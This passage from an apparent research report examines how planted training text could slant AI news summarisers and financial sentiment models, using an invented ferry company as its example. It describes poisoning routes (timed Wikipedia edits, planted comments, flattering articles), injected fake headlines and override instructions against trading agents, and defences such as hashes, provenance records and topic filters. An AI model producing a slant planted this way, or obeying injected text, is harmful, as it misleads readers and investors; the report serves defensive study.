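- Did a small supplier fine-tune the model? A small firm has few people to check its data for planted examples.
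- Does the product work in a language with little web text? A few publishers can then supply a large share of what the model learned from.

The table applies these questions to six common uses. The answers are rough judgements about typical products, not measurements.

| Use | Many acceptable outputs | Depends on a name | Adds up many texts | Acts without a reader | Small supplier | Little web text |
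|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News digests | Yes | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Market-sentiment feeds | Partly | Yes | Yes | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Reputation monitoring | Partly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Product recommendation | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Translation | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
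| Factual question answering | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

Market-sentiment feeds look most exposed, with reputation monitoring close behind. Both turn a stream of articles into a number for each company, and the person who uses the number may never see the articles. Many of these tools also rely on small specialised models. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, 2026) describes FinBERT, one of the most widely used, as a general language model fine-tuned on Reuters news and a collection of financial phrases.

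Factual question answering looks safest when a question has one right answer, such as how many ferries Tarrow recalled. But chatbots also get questions like "Which ferry company is safest?", which are requests for a recommendation. A translation model also has some freedom, such as choosing between "recall" and "repair", but it has to follow the source sentence by sentence, and anyone who reads both languages can compare the two texts. If a language has little text online, there may be few such people outside the country where it is spoken.

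### How many people get news this way

A news digest rarely triggers a trade, so the harm from a slanted one depends on how many people read it and whether they check it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called it their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette points out that use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

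Thirty-four per cent of these users had a chatbot summarise news, which is roughly 3 per cent of everyone surveyed. A third also said they used chatbots to translate news into their preferred language. The survey's chatbot figures exclude people who see summaries in a search engine or browser without asking for them, so the total audience for machine-written summaries is larger.

Many of these readers don't go back to the article. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original. That is fewer than half of the users, and people tend to overstate such habits. Users were also more likely to trust news from chatbots, with 44 per cent saying they did, compared with 17 per cent of non-users.

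### How ordinary errors hide a slant

The largest international test of chatbots' news answers found many mistakes. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The study extended earlier work by the BBC.

Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about news, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* notes that the results were somewhat better than in the BBC's first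 round. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

Chatbots do better when they only have to summarise an article they are given. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles, written by the tools built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. On average, the article supported 82.8 per cent of a summary's sentences and contradicted only 2.5 per cent. The remaining 14.7 per cent contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out, which could easily be a compliment to Tarrow.

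Tone changed much more often than facts did. The browsers gave 34.8 per cent of negative articles a more neutral summary. They toned down 41.2 per cent of articles that favoured the Republican Party but only 22.6 per cent of those hostile to it. This can happen without any poisoning, and Xia and colleagues suggest that it may simply reflect differences in how the articles express their views.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or dated models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews. Between 22 and 26 per cent of the summaries differed in sentiment from the interview. Most of these shifts were between negative and neutral, in either direction, which is about the size a careful attacker would want.

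This background noise makes a planted slant harder to detect. Suppose a summariser normally softens 35 per cent of negative articles, about the rate in the browser study, and a poisoned one softens 50 per cent of those about Tarrow. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would need about 65 negative articles about Tarrow for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A small ferry company might not get that many in several years. If the normal rate were 5 per cent and the poisoned rate 20 per cent, the auditor would need fewer than 30 articles to detect the same 15-point increase.

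### A net score that rises without any news

Many sentiment products report a net score, which is the positive share of articles minus the negative share. The following illustrative example uses percentages from the experiment in which a spun summariser made more of its BBC summaries positive, and it assumes that every summary counts as either positive or negative.

| | Positive | Negative | Net score |
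|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summariser | 41 per cent | 59 per cent | 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 |
| Slanted summariser | 65 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30 |

The articles are the same in both rows, but anyone who watches only the score would conclude that Tarrow's coverage had gone from mostly bad to mostly good.

Adding up more articles makes this worse. The typical random error in a net score is

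2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the positive share and n is the number of articles. With p at 0.41, this is 0.31 for ten articles and 0.10 for a hundred. The slant adds 0.48 in either case, so with ten articles it could pass for luck, and with a hundred it looks like a solid finding. A fund that has bought a bigger feed in order to get a more reliable signal will be more confident in the wrong answer.

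The example uses the summariser's best result on news. On the Newsroom dataset, where spinning barely worked, the same calculation gives a change from −0.02 to +0.03, which is too small to trade on.

A slanted summariser can also affect the score, but only if the product rates summaries instead of the articles themselves, as some do. The system in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) condenses related coverage into a representative summary before scoring it, so that a story doesn't count for more just because many outlets repeated it. This is a sensible defence against someone who floods the web with copies of one article, but it gives the summariser more influence over the result.

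The same system rescales its scores using past values. If a fund does this separately for each company, a constant slant mostly cancels out, because Tarrow's score is always inflated and only changes in it count. The slant would mislead the fund mainly in the period after a slanted model replaced a clean one. If the fund instead compares Tarrow's raw score with its competitors' scores, the slant does not cancel out.

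### Trading on a model's reading of the news

Researchers have found that language models' ratings of news can predict share prices, though the advantage seems to be shrinking. In *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), ChatGPT sorted news from the *Wall Street Journal* into good and bad. An investor who used the results to move money each month between shares and safe assets would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much that excess return fluctuates.

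Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave headlines about 3,895 American stocks to models from six providers and asked them to rate how each headline would affect the share price. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average rating went with a 0.09 per cent higher return the next day. In 2024 alone, the link was about half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

The models often disagreed. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four providers rated the headline good for the next day and two rated it bad. OpenAI's and Microsoft's services gave opposite answers even though they ran the same model. A fund therefore has no single correct rating to check a suspicious one against, but it could look for a model that always differs from the others on one particular company.

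Cheng and colleagues also found weak evidence that investors act on such ratings. When the models disagreed about a stock, its returns over the following week tended to be lower, and this link weakened by 67 per cent during ChatGPT outages. The change was only marginally significant.

Other results are less favourable to news-based trading. *Track or Follow?* (2026) tested a trading system that read news from the web and found no detectable gain. The model's assessments matched price movements best on the day of the event, which suggests that the market had usually reacted by the time the system could trade. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026), written from a hedge fund's perspective, calls sentiment signals unstable because the same news can push prices either way depending on what investors expected. It adds that most systems don't control for the quality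 of their sources.

A fund can lose money by trading on a slanted rating even if the signal is too weak for an honest rating to have made any. The number of people who trade on such ratings may also be growing. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com now let retail customers connect AI agents to their accounts.

### Tests with manipulated headlines

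Most security research on these systems studies attacks that change the text an already trained model reads. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading program that combined price forecasts with headline ratings, and ran it on 14 months of real data. They altered headlines on only one day. In one attack, they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, so the software no longer recognised the company. In the other, they added negative text that a browser doesn't display.

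FinBERT misclassified 99 per cent of the headlines with swapped letters and 67 per cent of those with hidden text. The trading program's annual return fell by up to 17.7 percentage points, and by 3.67 on average according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The program still made a profit, so its owner might never have noticed the drop. An attacker who slanted the model's weights would not need access to the headlines, and the slant could affect trades on every trading day.

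Wang and Saxena added visible, made-up items to the news that an agent based on GPT-4o-mini read before trading 15 American stocks. Over about 10,000 decisions, false information changed the agent's choice 62 per cent of the time, while instructions to ignore its rules worked only 14 per cent of the time. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation after inflating revenue, changed the decision for every stock in every run. Made-up items that read like facts still succeeded 93 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, so using a bigger model was not a reliable fix.

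The weaker results are more relevant to slanted summaries. Vague claims that opinion had turned for or against a stock changed about half of the decisions. In a second set of tests, items that only described a mood worked 26 per cent of the time, and the resulting trades went in the intended direction barely more often than chance. A softened verb in a summary is more like these items than like a false report of an arrest. It would probably change few individual trades, and an attacker would have to rely on the effect building up over many articles.

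Sentiment models also make mistakes when nobody has poisoned them, which makes poisoning harder to notice. If a model rates losses as good news for any company, nobody will think it odd when it does so for Tarrow. Cioboata and Bildea had a language model swap key terms in financial sentences, such as "profit" for "loss", without changing names or numbers. FinBERT kept its original rating in 90.85 per cent of cases. The test assumes that one swapped word reverses the correct rating, which may not hold for every sentence, but even a much lower figure would be bad. In the opposite test, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, reworded texts without changing their meaning and misled models such as FinBERT with a success rate of 93.4 per cent.

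Poisoned training data has had less attention in this setting. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes an experiment on models that forecast prices from past prices. Reversing the labels on 10 per cent of the training samples increased trading losses by more than 130 per cent. The attackers chose which labels to reverse according to the money at stake, and someone who poisoned a sentiment model could do the same by concentrating on the companies they planned to trade. But the experiment involved no news, so it can't show how many slanted articles or ratings an attacker would need.

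*AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that studies of trading agents generally keep no record of which inputs went into each decision and where they came from. Without such a record, a fund that lost money on Tarrow couldn't easily tell whether a false article or a slanted model caused the loss.

### Do slanted summaries change readers' minds?

Slanted text shifts readers' opinions slightly. Researchers usually report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If d is 0.25, a randomly chosen person who read the slanted text has about a 57 per cent chance of leaning further in its direction than a randomly chosen person who didn't. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

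In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read about a general strike in Seattle and a series of student protests. The text came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote with its default framing or a deliberately liberal or conservative one.

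| Experiment | Text | Compared with | Shift towards the text's slant (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Summary stressing benefits | No summary | 0.25 |
| Xu and colleagues | Summary stressing harms | No summary | 0.27 |
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o's default framing | Wikipedia | 0.14 (towards liberal views) |
| Shu and colleagues | Liberal framing | Wikipedia | 0.28 |
| Shu and colleagues | Conservative framing | Wikipedia | 0.13 |

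The history experiment is closer to the Tarrow case because all of its summaries were factually accurate. They still shifted readers' opinions on related political questions. The liberal framing moved opinions by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, with shifts among liberals, moderates and conservatives. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

People's intentions were harder to change than their attitudes. In the search experiment, summaries that stressed harms moved both intentions and support for policies by a little over 0.2, but summaries that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. This is mildly reassuring about a company that wants praise and less so about one that wants to damage a competitor. However, the difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant. Summaries that stressed benefits also changed attitudes more among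 people who knew little about the issue, and most readers know little about any given ferry company.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a much larger effect, from a shopping experiment by Alessa's team. People who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for people who read the original reviews. The experiment had only 70 participants. The researchers also chose summaries that had changed the sentiment drastically, for example from negative to positive, so the result is better evidence of the effect of an extreme slant than of an average summary.

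Readers may not notice the influence. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of a study in which people wrote with a biased AI assistant. Their views moved towards the assistant's position, most were unaware of its bias, and warnings before or after the task made no difference. A disclaimer under a news summary might be just as ineffective, though writing with an assistant is a more active task than reading.

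An effect of 0.14 would hardly matter for one reader, but it could matter in a close election or during a safety scare if a widely used summariser gave all its users the same slant at once. None of these experiments was about a company in the news, so any estimate of the effect on Tarrow's reputation is a guess.

### Planted text in products people use

Anyone can pay for fake reviews, and these count for more in Amazon's review summaries than in its average star ratings. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) explains that Amazon's software first picks out the themes that reviewers mention most often, then rates the sentiment of the reviews that mention them, and finally has a small language model write a paragraph. Fake reviews tend to be long, very positive and similar to one another, so they mention the common themes more often than honest reviews do.

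Zhai and Ching couldn't see which reviews were fake, so they compared products that were more and less likely to have them, using signs such as whether Amazon itself was the seller. The suspicious products had more positive summaries than their star ratings would suggest. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of these products improved by around 20 per cent, while those of products sold by Amazon worsened by around 10 per cent. The difference in sentiment disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more to buy. This supports the explanation that fake reviews made the summaries more positive, although other differences between the sellers could also contribute.

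The fake reviews were in the text the software analyzed, not in its training data, and their writers were probably targeting human shoppers. The false stories about James Talarico and Donald Trump seem to have reached AI summaries through search rather than training. None of these is a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning the training data of a deployed news or sentiment product, and it isn't clear whether there has been one.

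A case of data poisoning would be hard to confirm because the developer usually holds most of the evidence and has little reason to publish it. A small supplier of sentiment models might not have kept the evidence.

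## Controls on training corpora

A developer can try to stop planted text at several stages before a model learns from it. Crawlers collect pages, software extracts the plain text, filters discard most of it, and other suppliers later provide the fine-tuning examples. Each stage has controls, but most are designed to detect tampering or falsehood, and a flattering page about Tarrow Ferries may involve neither.

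### Checking that a page has not changed

Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the content at an address that a dataset already lists. A cryptographic hash reveals the change. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but altering one pixel or comma produces a completely different one. The dataset's maintainer computes the hash H(x) of the original file x and publishes it beside the address. Anyone who later downloads a file x′ from that address keeps it only if

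H(x′) = H(x)

Carlini and colleagues recommended that the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied publish hashes, and six now do. They also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind 75 per cent of the downloads they had logged. Hashes are useless if nobody checks them. Two older collections of celebrity faces had always included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one checked them.

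Checking images against their original hashes also rejects those that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website resized them. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

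Hashes offer less protection for a news summariser. Text corpora rely heavily on archived copies of pages, and a hash can show that nobody has altered a copy since the crawler stored it, but not that the page was trustworthy at the time. As Carlini and colleagues point out, Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare its pages with. If Tarrow's publicists put up a flattering page before the crawler arrived, its hash will still be valid.

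*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, recommends a consensus check for crawled data. For example, a developer could trust a picture's caption only if the picture and caption appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This is reasonable for captions but could favor propaganda when applied to news, because the Pravda network's stories and China's scripted articles appear on many sites, while a local reporter's exclusive about Tarrow's battery seals may appear on only one.

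### Leaving time to undo Wikipedia edits

An attacker who knows when Wikipedia's software will copy an article can insert a false sentence just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent this. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on English Wikipedia. If the software could reach an article at any moment in a 24-hour period, the chance that it would miss a single badly timed edit is roughly

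1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

That leaves about 10 per cent of articles exposed. This figure isn't comparable with the 6.5 per cent success rate that the same researchers estimated for the predictable system, because that rate was a deliberately cautious lower bound. Random order should help, but these numbers don't show how much. The 10 per cent estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to put the sentence back each time a volunteer removes it.

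The other proposal is to take the snapshot, hold it for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90 per cent within a day, so a one-day delay would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. The corrections must come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete honest text.

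A one-day delay would barely affect developers, since the Wikipedia text in Olmo 3 was already more than two years old when the model came out. But articles with few regular editors would remain exposed, as would Wikipedias in smaller languages. The delay also wouldn't keep out an accurate, well-sourced paragraph on Tarrow's safety awards, because no editor would remove it.

### Treating comments separately

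The extraction program used for Olmo 3 usually kept readers' comments along with the main text of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could recognise comments and either delete them or filter them more strictly, for example by quality or age. This looks feasible, because they found comments in their scan by searching the page code for the signatures of common comment platforms.

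Deleting comments would stop most of this attack, and little text would be lost, given that the scan found comments on only 3.4 per cent of pages. The developer would lose some useful text, such as a ferry passenger describing the smoke or a reader correcting a journalist's mistake. The method would miss comments on unfamiliar platforms and wouldn't affect anything a site's owner publishes, including state newspapers and sponsored articles.

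Graf and colleagues also suggest flagging whole pages on which anyone can post without an account, or giving them less weight in training. This is less precise, because if a local newspaper has an open comment section, the developer would discount its reporting along with the comments. That would reduce the amount of honest text about Tarrow and could increase the share that comes from the company's own publicity.

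Developers could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls. If an article from 2023 has no comments in one crawl and 40 comments praising Tarrow in the next, the developer can flag the new text. This requires storing and matching several crawls, and many flags would be false alarms, because honest readers also add comments after an article is published. The comparison can't detect planted comments on a page crawled only once, or those posted before the first crawl.

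Carlini and colleagues are sceptical about judging pages by how much they change, since there is no normal amount of change for a web page. Graf and colleagues' version avoids part of this problem by looking only at what visitors have added. Nobody has yet tested any of these suggestions on a real corpus.

Website owners can also make commenting harder for automated accounts by requiring people to log in, limiting how often they can post and checking for repetitive comments. Because a large share of the sites with comments run on platforms such as WordPress, changing a few platforms could protect many pages. A developer who only downloads the pages has no control over these measures.

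### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

The controls described so far apply regardless of a page's topic. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, went further and removed text on subjects where they expected propaganda. TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde. Its training text came mostly from public web collections, including CulturaX and FineWeb-2, which both contain state media.

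Bergmanis and colleagues first filtered by web address, using public and custom blocklists to remove sites in every language, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. They describe complying with the sanctions and restrictions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. That may be right, but the EU rules they cite ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and it isn't obvious that training a model on a page counts as either.

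They then removed repeated text. Their software marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already appeared, and dropped a document if more than half of it consisted of such paragraphs. This is a useful defence against networks that publish one article on dozens of sites, but it doesn't catch translations, because a French version and a Polish version share almost no word sequences. The team had too much English text to run this check on it, so they relied on whatever deduplication the makers of the original datasets had done.

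The researchers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strong anti-Western sentiment in the remaining Russian text. They therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

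Their reason was that Russian law punishes one side of these debates, while people writing in the other languages can argue both. Since March 2022, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 effectively criminalises public expression that departs from the state's position on LGBT rights. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so what remains online about these subjects is likely to be one-sided even when its authors aren't propagandists.

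This is a good reason to distrust the text, but a keyword filter can't distinguish propaganda from other writing on the same subject. An article that celebrates the invasion and one that documents a war crime both contain words like "army" and "shelling". The filter could have removed reporting by exiled Russian journalists, family histories of the Second World War and advice for gay teenagers. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from public discussion in forums. The filter would also miss an article that blames gas prices entirely on Brussels, because the article's keywords would be economic.

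#### When a filter makes the slant worse

Whether a filter like this reduces a slant depends on how much honest text it removes. If it removes a share a of the planted documents and a share b of the honest ones, the planted share of what remains is

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + h(1 − b))

where p and h are the original numbers of planted and honest documents about the subject. The table shows some illustrative results for 250 planted and 5,000 honest documents.

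| Filter | Planted documents left | Honest documents left | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 5,000 | 4.8 per cent |
| Blocklist that removes 90 per cent of planted text only | 25 | 5,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| Topic filter that removes 90 per cent of both | 25 | 500 | 4.8 per cent |
| Topic filter that removes 50 per cent of planted and 90 per cent of honest text | 125 | 500 | 20.0 per cent |

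A topic filter that treats all text on a subject alike reduces the number of planted documents but leaves their share unchanged. The outcome in the last row could occur if propagandists learned to avoid the obvious keywords while ordinary writers kept using them.

TildeOpen also learns about the war from Ukrainian, Polish and English text, which probably helps but may not fully prevent slanted answers in Russian. When researchers trained Llama 2 on Chinese scripted news, the resulting slant was weaker in English than in Chinese. Honest reporting in other languages may similarly lose some of its influence when a user switches to Russian.

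#### Who decides, and did it work?

Governments and regulators drew up the official blocklists, and an outlet can challenge a sanction in court, as RT France did unsuccessfully in 2022. The company's own researchers chose the four themes for the topic filter. The writers whose work the filter removed will probably never find out, and have no one to appeal to.

That is tolerable for one model whose builders have explained what they did. It would be more worrying if large developers did it without saying so, or if a government chose the themes. The same software could remove every cluster about police violence or strikes, and the developer could call this quality filtering.

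Nobody knows whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues write that training at this scale was too expensive for meaningful ablation studies, which compare models trained with and without one component. They also did not test the model for political bias, partly because many of its languages lack suitable tests, and they warn that it may still reproduce Russian propaganda. Comparing two much smaller models, one trained without the topic filter, would have cost far less and given at least a rough answer.

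Part of the evidence for the filter is also weaker than it looks. Bergmanis and colleagues cite a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false stories in about a third of their answers. Most of those answers probably came from live search, which a training filter can't affect. The case for removing the sanctioned sites doesn't depend on the audit, because a developer loses little by leaving them out.

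### Why the source matters more than the text

If Tarrow's publicists write 300 accurate articles about its punctuality, new terminals and charity work, a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong with them.

Automated filters also have trouble detecting poisoned text. A filter that discards the examples a model finds least predictable would probably miss an accurate, flattering article, because such an article is more predictable than a wrong label. Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that a planted preference survived every data filter they tested.

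Information about the source can reveal signs of poisoning that aren't in the text. All 300 articles may come from domains that the same firm registered in the same month. The supposed American think tank looked suspicious because it published half a million words in nine days.

A provenance record for each piece of training text would include its web address, crawl date and hash, whether visitors could edit the page, and every change the developer made afterwards. The NSA recommends an add-only ledger with cryptographic signatures, so that nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry. Carlini and colleagues suggest making such logs public for shared datasets. Everyone could then check that they had received the same data, and a dishonest maintainer couldn't send a poisoned copy to one chosen customer.

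The records are also useful after an attack. If a journalist reveals in 2028 that a network of sites was working for Tarrow, a developer with good records can find every document from those sites and estimate how much of the text about ferries they supplied. Without records, the developer would have to search trillions of tokens for pages that may no longer exist online.

Developers could also use the records to look for names whose coverage comes from too few sources. For each company, software would count the independent publishers behind the text and calculate the largest publisher's share of it. If one publisher had written 60 per cent of the text about Tarrow but only 5 per cent of the text about its competitors, someone could investigate. The check would be expensive, but developers already run several filters on each page. It would miss attacks that never mention the name, and it would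 flag many small companies that get little press.

Source checks have a serious weakness because websites copy text from each other. Most of the Chinese state media text in CulturaX came from sites the outlets don't run, so a provenance record would name only the blog or forum that reposted the article. A developer would have to combine the records with a search for copied passages to find the original source.

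A complete record isn't enough to determine which sources a developer should trust. The NSA makes this point about content credentials, signed labels that show where a file came from and how people have edited it. They help establish that a file is authentic, but not that its contents are true. Someone still has to decide whether material from Tarrow's press office belongs in the corpus, and in what proportion.

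### Suppliers of fine-tuning examples

Provenance is easier to manage in fine-tuning because the datasets are smaller and the developer often knows who supplied them. It also matters more, since a few dozen planted examples can slant a model's answers.

The NSA recommends that suppliers digitally sign their datasets. The supplier uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone alters an example after signing, the check fails. Its guide extends this recommendation to all later training stages, including the human feedback used to rank answers. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, and the developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

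Signatures stop an outsider from tampering with a dataset on its way to the developer. A supplier can still sign its own slanted examples, but the signature makes it harder to deny responsibility. If every pair carries its writer's identity, the developer can compare contributors. An annotator whose summaries of Tarrow are always kinder than everyone else's would stand out, but only if several people had summarised similar articles.

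Version records help to establish when a slant entered a dataset. Suppose a newspaper notices that its summariser has described Tarrow more favourably since March. If the supplier has kept every version of the dataset, someone can list the examples added between the February and March releases and read those that mention ferries. The NSA advises storing each lasting change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The expense is mostly storage, though privacy rules or contracts may sometimes require a supplier to delete old material.

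The guide also says that customers should strongly consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign this without ever having looked for slanted examples, so the certification doesn't show that the data is free of them.

A newspaper or bank could use its contract to require the supplier to name its subcontractors, disclose any clients it does publicity for, keep the training data for several years and let an outside auditor inspect it after a complaint. These terms would make it harder for a small supplier to lose evidence of poisoning. Large customers can probably get them. Someone who downloads a free model has no contract, so their only option is to choose a model whose makers have published their training data.

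### What official texts require

Several governments have written rules or advice that bear on training data. None would reliably catch an accurate but flattering set of articles.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Most relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
| US-led guide on AI data security (May 2025) | Voluntary | Hashes, signatures, provenance records and supplier certification |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks (March 2025) | Voluntary | Checking downloads against published hashes |
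| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Limited to high-risk systems | Measures against data poisoning |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Public summary of training content |
| California's AB 2013 | In force since January 2026, under challenge in court | Public summary of datasets |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025 | Rejecting sources with more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful content |

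The US-led guide comes closest, because its provenance and version records would help someone trace a slant after noticing it, but nobody has to follow it. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide, and doesn't list news organisations. The guide calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and says it can't yet prescribe precise methods. It advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now, which would rule out crawled data for most small developers.

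The guide recommends adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. But five months later, the 250-document study showed that extra clean text doesn't protect a model from the gibberish attack. More clean text would probably help against a slant only if it concerned the same name as the poisoned text.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes a related attack in which poisoning makes a model summarise incorrectly when a request contains a certain word. A summary can be slanted without being incorrect, so a developer who tested only for errors would miss it. NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult, so it also advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted part of the product and limit the damage its output can do. For a trading firm, that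 could mean never letting one model's rating of the news trigger a large trade.

#### Disclosure in Europe and California

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, where appropriate, but only in high-risk systems. These include software for hiring and for assessing people's credit. An ordinary news summariser or a fund's sentiment feed would normally fall outside this category.

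Article 53 covers general-purpose models, including the ones behind most chatbots, and requires their providers to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template asks large providers to list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. An outsider could use this list to check whether a big state newspaper was in the corpus, but it wouldn't reveal 250 planted pages on small sites or comments on somebody else's articles. Compliance is also patchy. The AI Accountability Lab counted 20 missing summaries in August 2026.

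Article 53 also requires providers to respect copyright holders' decisions to opt their work out of training, as Bergmanis and colleagues explain. This protects publishers, but it could make a slant slightly more likely, because each newspaper that opts out leaves less independent reporting in the corpus to balance publicity and propaganda.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish what the law calls a "high-level summary" of their datasets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The summary must cover twelve topics. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a policy group that supports the law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply.

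xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has asked the courts to block the law. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it. Loring (2026), a lawyer writing for the firm Jones Walker, stresses that the judge ruled only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November.

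Popular AI notes that AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. A summary may still name a dataset and give its collection dates, which can rule out some explanations for a slant. If a model's data ends in 2023, articles planted in 2025 can't have caused its slant on Tarrow. To show that planted articles did cause a slant, an investigator would need the documents themselves.

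#### China's sampling threshold

Of these texts, only China's standard for generative AI services sets a numerical limit on what a source may contain. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample of its content. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful, the developer may not use the source.

The threshold applies to whole sources, so it could exclude a site that consists mostly of fraud or pornography, but it is far too coarse to catch planted text. A site where 4 per cent of the articles were planted would pass even if the reviewers could recognise every planted article. In practice, the reviewers would have no reason to mark praise of a ferry company as harmful.

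The standard could also create a political slant without any deliberate poisoning. Its definition of illegal and harmful content includes text that incites subversion or damages the country's image. A Chinese-language news site that often criticises the government could exceed the 5 per cent limit for such content and be excluded from the corpus, while a state newspaper would pass easily. Developers who followed the rule would then train their models on a larger share of official text.

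## Testing a finished model for a planted slant

A newspaper that buys a summariser usually can't inspect the training corpus, but it can give the model any article it likes. In a name-swap test, the newspaper makes two copies of each article, one naming Tarrow Ferries and the other naming a similar company, here an invented competitor called Calder Line. It then has the model summarise both and compares the results. Only the name differs, so a consistent difference between the summaries comes from how the model treats the two names. The original articles can be about any ferry company, which helps when the suspect name gets little coverage.

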